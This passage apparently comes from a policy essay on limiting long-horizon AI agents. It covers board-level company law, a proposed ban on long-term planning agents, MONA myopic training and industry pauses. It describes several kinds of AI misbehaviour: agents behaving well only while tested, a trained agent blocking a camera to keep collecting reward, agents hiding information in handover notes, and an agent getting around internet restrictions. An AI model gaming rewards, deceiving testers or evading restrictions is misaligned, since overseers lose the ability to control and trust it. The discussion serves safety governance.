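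Company law slows this down at board level. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires every corporate director to be a natural person, so an agent can't join a board. Directors can still approve whatever an agent recommends, but liability gives them a stronger reason to examine it first, because shareholders who lose money can sue directors but not an agent.

Companies currently delegate tasks much more readily than decisions about direction. At Anthropic, the share of research work that Claude did from start to finish, with people supervising, rose from almost none early in 2026 to about a quarter by August. OpenAI says humans are still central to its research. Outside the AI industry, Pethokoukis (2026) argued in May, in *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, that a new record for autonomous work wouldn't by itself persuade American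 companies to give up control. These companies have good reason to be cautious with today's agents, so their behavior doesn't show what they would do with better ones.

Delegation would also make it easier to train better planners. If thousands of companies let agents make decisions that last one to five years, developers could train on the results, as long as the companies agreed to share them. After ten years, developers might have more cases than any human executive sees in a career, but they would still learn little from those cases about plans that take thirty years to judge.

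### A legal limit on long-term planners

People could also decide to keep agents from planning far ahead. Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt and colleagues proposed a law to do this in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a 2024 article in *Science*. They are concerned about long-term planning agents, which prefer the plan they expect to best serve a goal over a long period. A very capable agent of this kind would have a reason to stop people from interfering with its goal.

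Cohen and colleagues argue that testing can't establish that such an agent is safe. An agent that recognizes the test can behave well until it is over, and a test that gives the agent a real opportunity to take control is dangerous. They therefore want governments to ban developers from building the most capable long-term planning agents and to control the resources needed to build them. Less capable planners would remain legal. The limit would be based on how dangerous an agent could be, so it would fall at three months of work only by coincidence.

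Regulators could enforce the ban by requiring developers to report large training runs and by inspecting how they trained their models. Stopping a company from running legal agents one after another would be harder. Suppose a port authority runs 80 three-month agents in a row over twenty years, each reading the previous one's notes. The authority tells each one to maximize the port's traffic in the twentieth year. Nobody has trained a new long-term planner, so there is no training run to report, but the chain as a whole chooses its actions for their distant effects.

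A law could cover whole systems as well as single models. Regulators would then have to distinguish a chain of agents from a port authority whose staff use agents to carry out their own thirty-year plan. One possible test is whether people set the goals and can change them at each handover. A chain would be easier to supervise than a single long-running agent, because its agents pass on their plans in written notes that an inspector can read, unless they learn to hide information in the notes.

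How much the loophole matters depends on how well agents can divide a long project into shorter tasks. If they do it badly, the chain will plan badly and the law will preserve a real limit. If they do it well, the ban would stop only the companies that obeyed its purpose as well as its wording.

### Training without distant rewards

A developer could make agents short-sighted through training instead. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a method for this in 2025, in *MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking*. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for every reward that follows it. In its simplest form, the credit for the action at step $t$ is

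$$G_t=\sum_{k\ge t} r_k,$$

where $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$. MONA replaces this with

$$G_t=r_t+a_t.$$

The term $a_t$ is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later. The agent gets no credit for what actually happens later.

In one experiment, an agent in a simple simulated world earned a reward for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera was supposed to end the task after the first box. With ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera with one box and then push in more. Blocking the camera brings no immediate reward, so under MONA the agent is rewarded for it only if the overseer approves. The agent trained with MONA pushed in a single box, as intended.

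This protection would also keep agents from learning long-range strategies that people don't already recognize as good. An agent trained this way can still help with a fifty-year harbor, because an engineer can reward it for surveying the currents. But its foresight in training comes from her, so it can't discover from later results that her ideas about harbors are wrong.

Running such agents in sequence wouldn't remove the limit by itself, since each would still have learned only from immediate rewards and approval. The limit would weaken if the developer trained new agents on the results of the whole chain. It could weaken even without training if managers kept the instructions and notes from chains that made money and discarded the rest. After several years, the remaining instructions would tend to contain whatever methods had made money in the long run, including tricks that no overseer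 had approved. To keep the limit, a company would have to avoid this selection as well as the training, although choosing what has worked is normal business practice.

To enforce short-sighted training, inspectors would need to see the training code, the rewards and the results the developer used, because examining the finished agents would not be enough. Anthropic gave METR a good deal of such access over eleven weeks, but it did so voluntarily and decided what METR could publish. A developer's willingness to continue short-sighted training would depend on what it was giving up. It would lose little if Barak and Edelman are right that long-range strategies bring little advantage, but if they are wrong, a competitor using ordinary training could pull ahead.

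### Pauses and calls to slow down

In an essay published on September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed. The essay came out during METR's study, and the faster pace that METR found at Anthropic continued into October. Anthropic was also preparing for what could be the largest stock market listing ever, which gives it a strong reason not to fall behind.

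Crossing Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research doesn't require the company to stop either. The measures Rodriguez describes concern security and monitoring. After announcing that it had crossed the threshold, Anthropic said only that it was evaluating what this meant. McCandlish has promised a report with further safety measures.

In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning, and it restarted its largest planned training run on August 28. In September, it paused training and tool use for its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. The Associated Press reported that training would resume only when OpenAI was confident in additional safeguards. OpenAI's researchers still used more agent time in October than in September, so the pause did not stop AI from contributing to research. Both pauses responded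 to particular incidents, and a company that resumes work once it has better safeguards is not trying to keep agents at a fixed level.

A pause would create a ceiling regime only if it lasted about ten years and bound companies and governments that never wanted it. Large training runs need many chips and a lot of electricity, so inspectors can find them, but finding them becomes harder as algorithms improve. If better algorithms kept tripling the effect of computing each year, matching the results of today's $10 billion training run would cost about $170,000 in ten years, even without cheaper chips. If the pause halved the exponential rate of improvement, it would still cost only about $41 million. A lasting pause would therefore also have to restrict research on algorithms, which is much easier to hide than a data center.

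A pause in training would also leave existing agents in use. If they could already do three months' work, their owners could run them in sequence and spend the pause improving the harness, the notes and the reviews. To forbid that, governments would have to control how people use agents as well as how companies train them. Stricter controls on use would mean losing more of the cheap three-month work.
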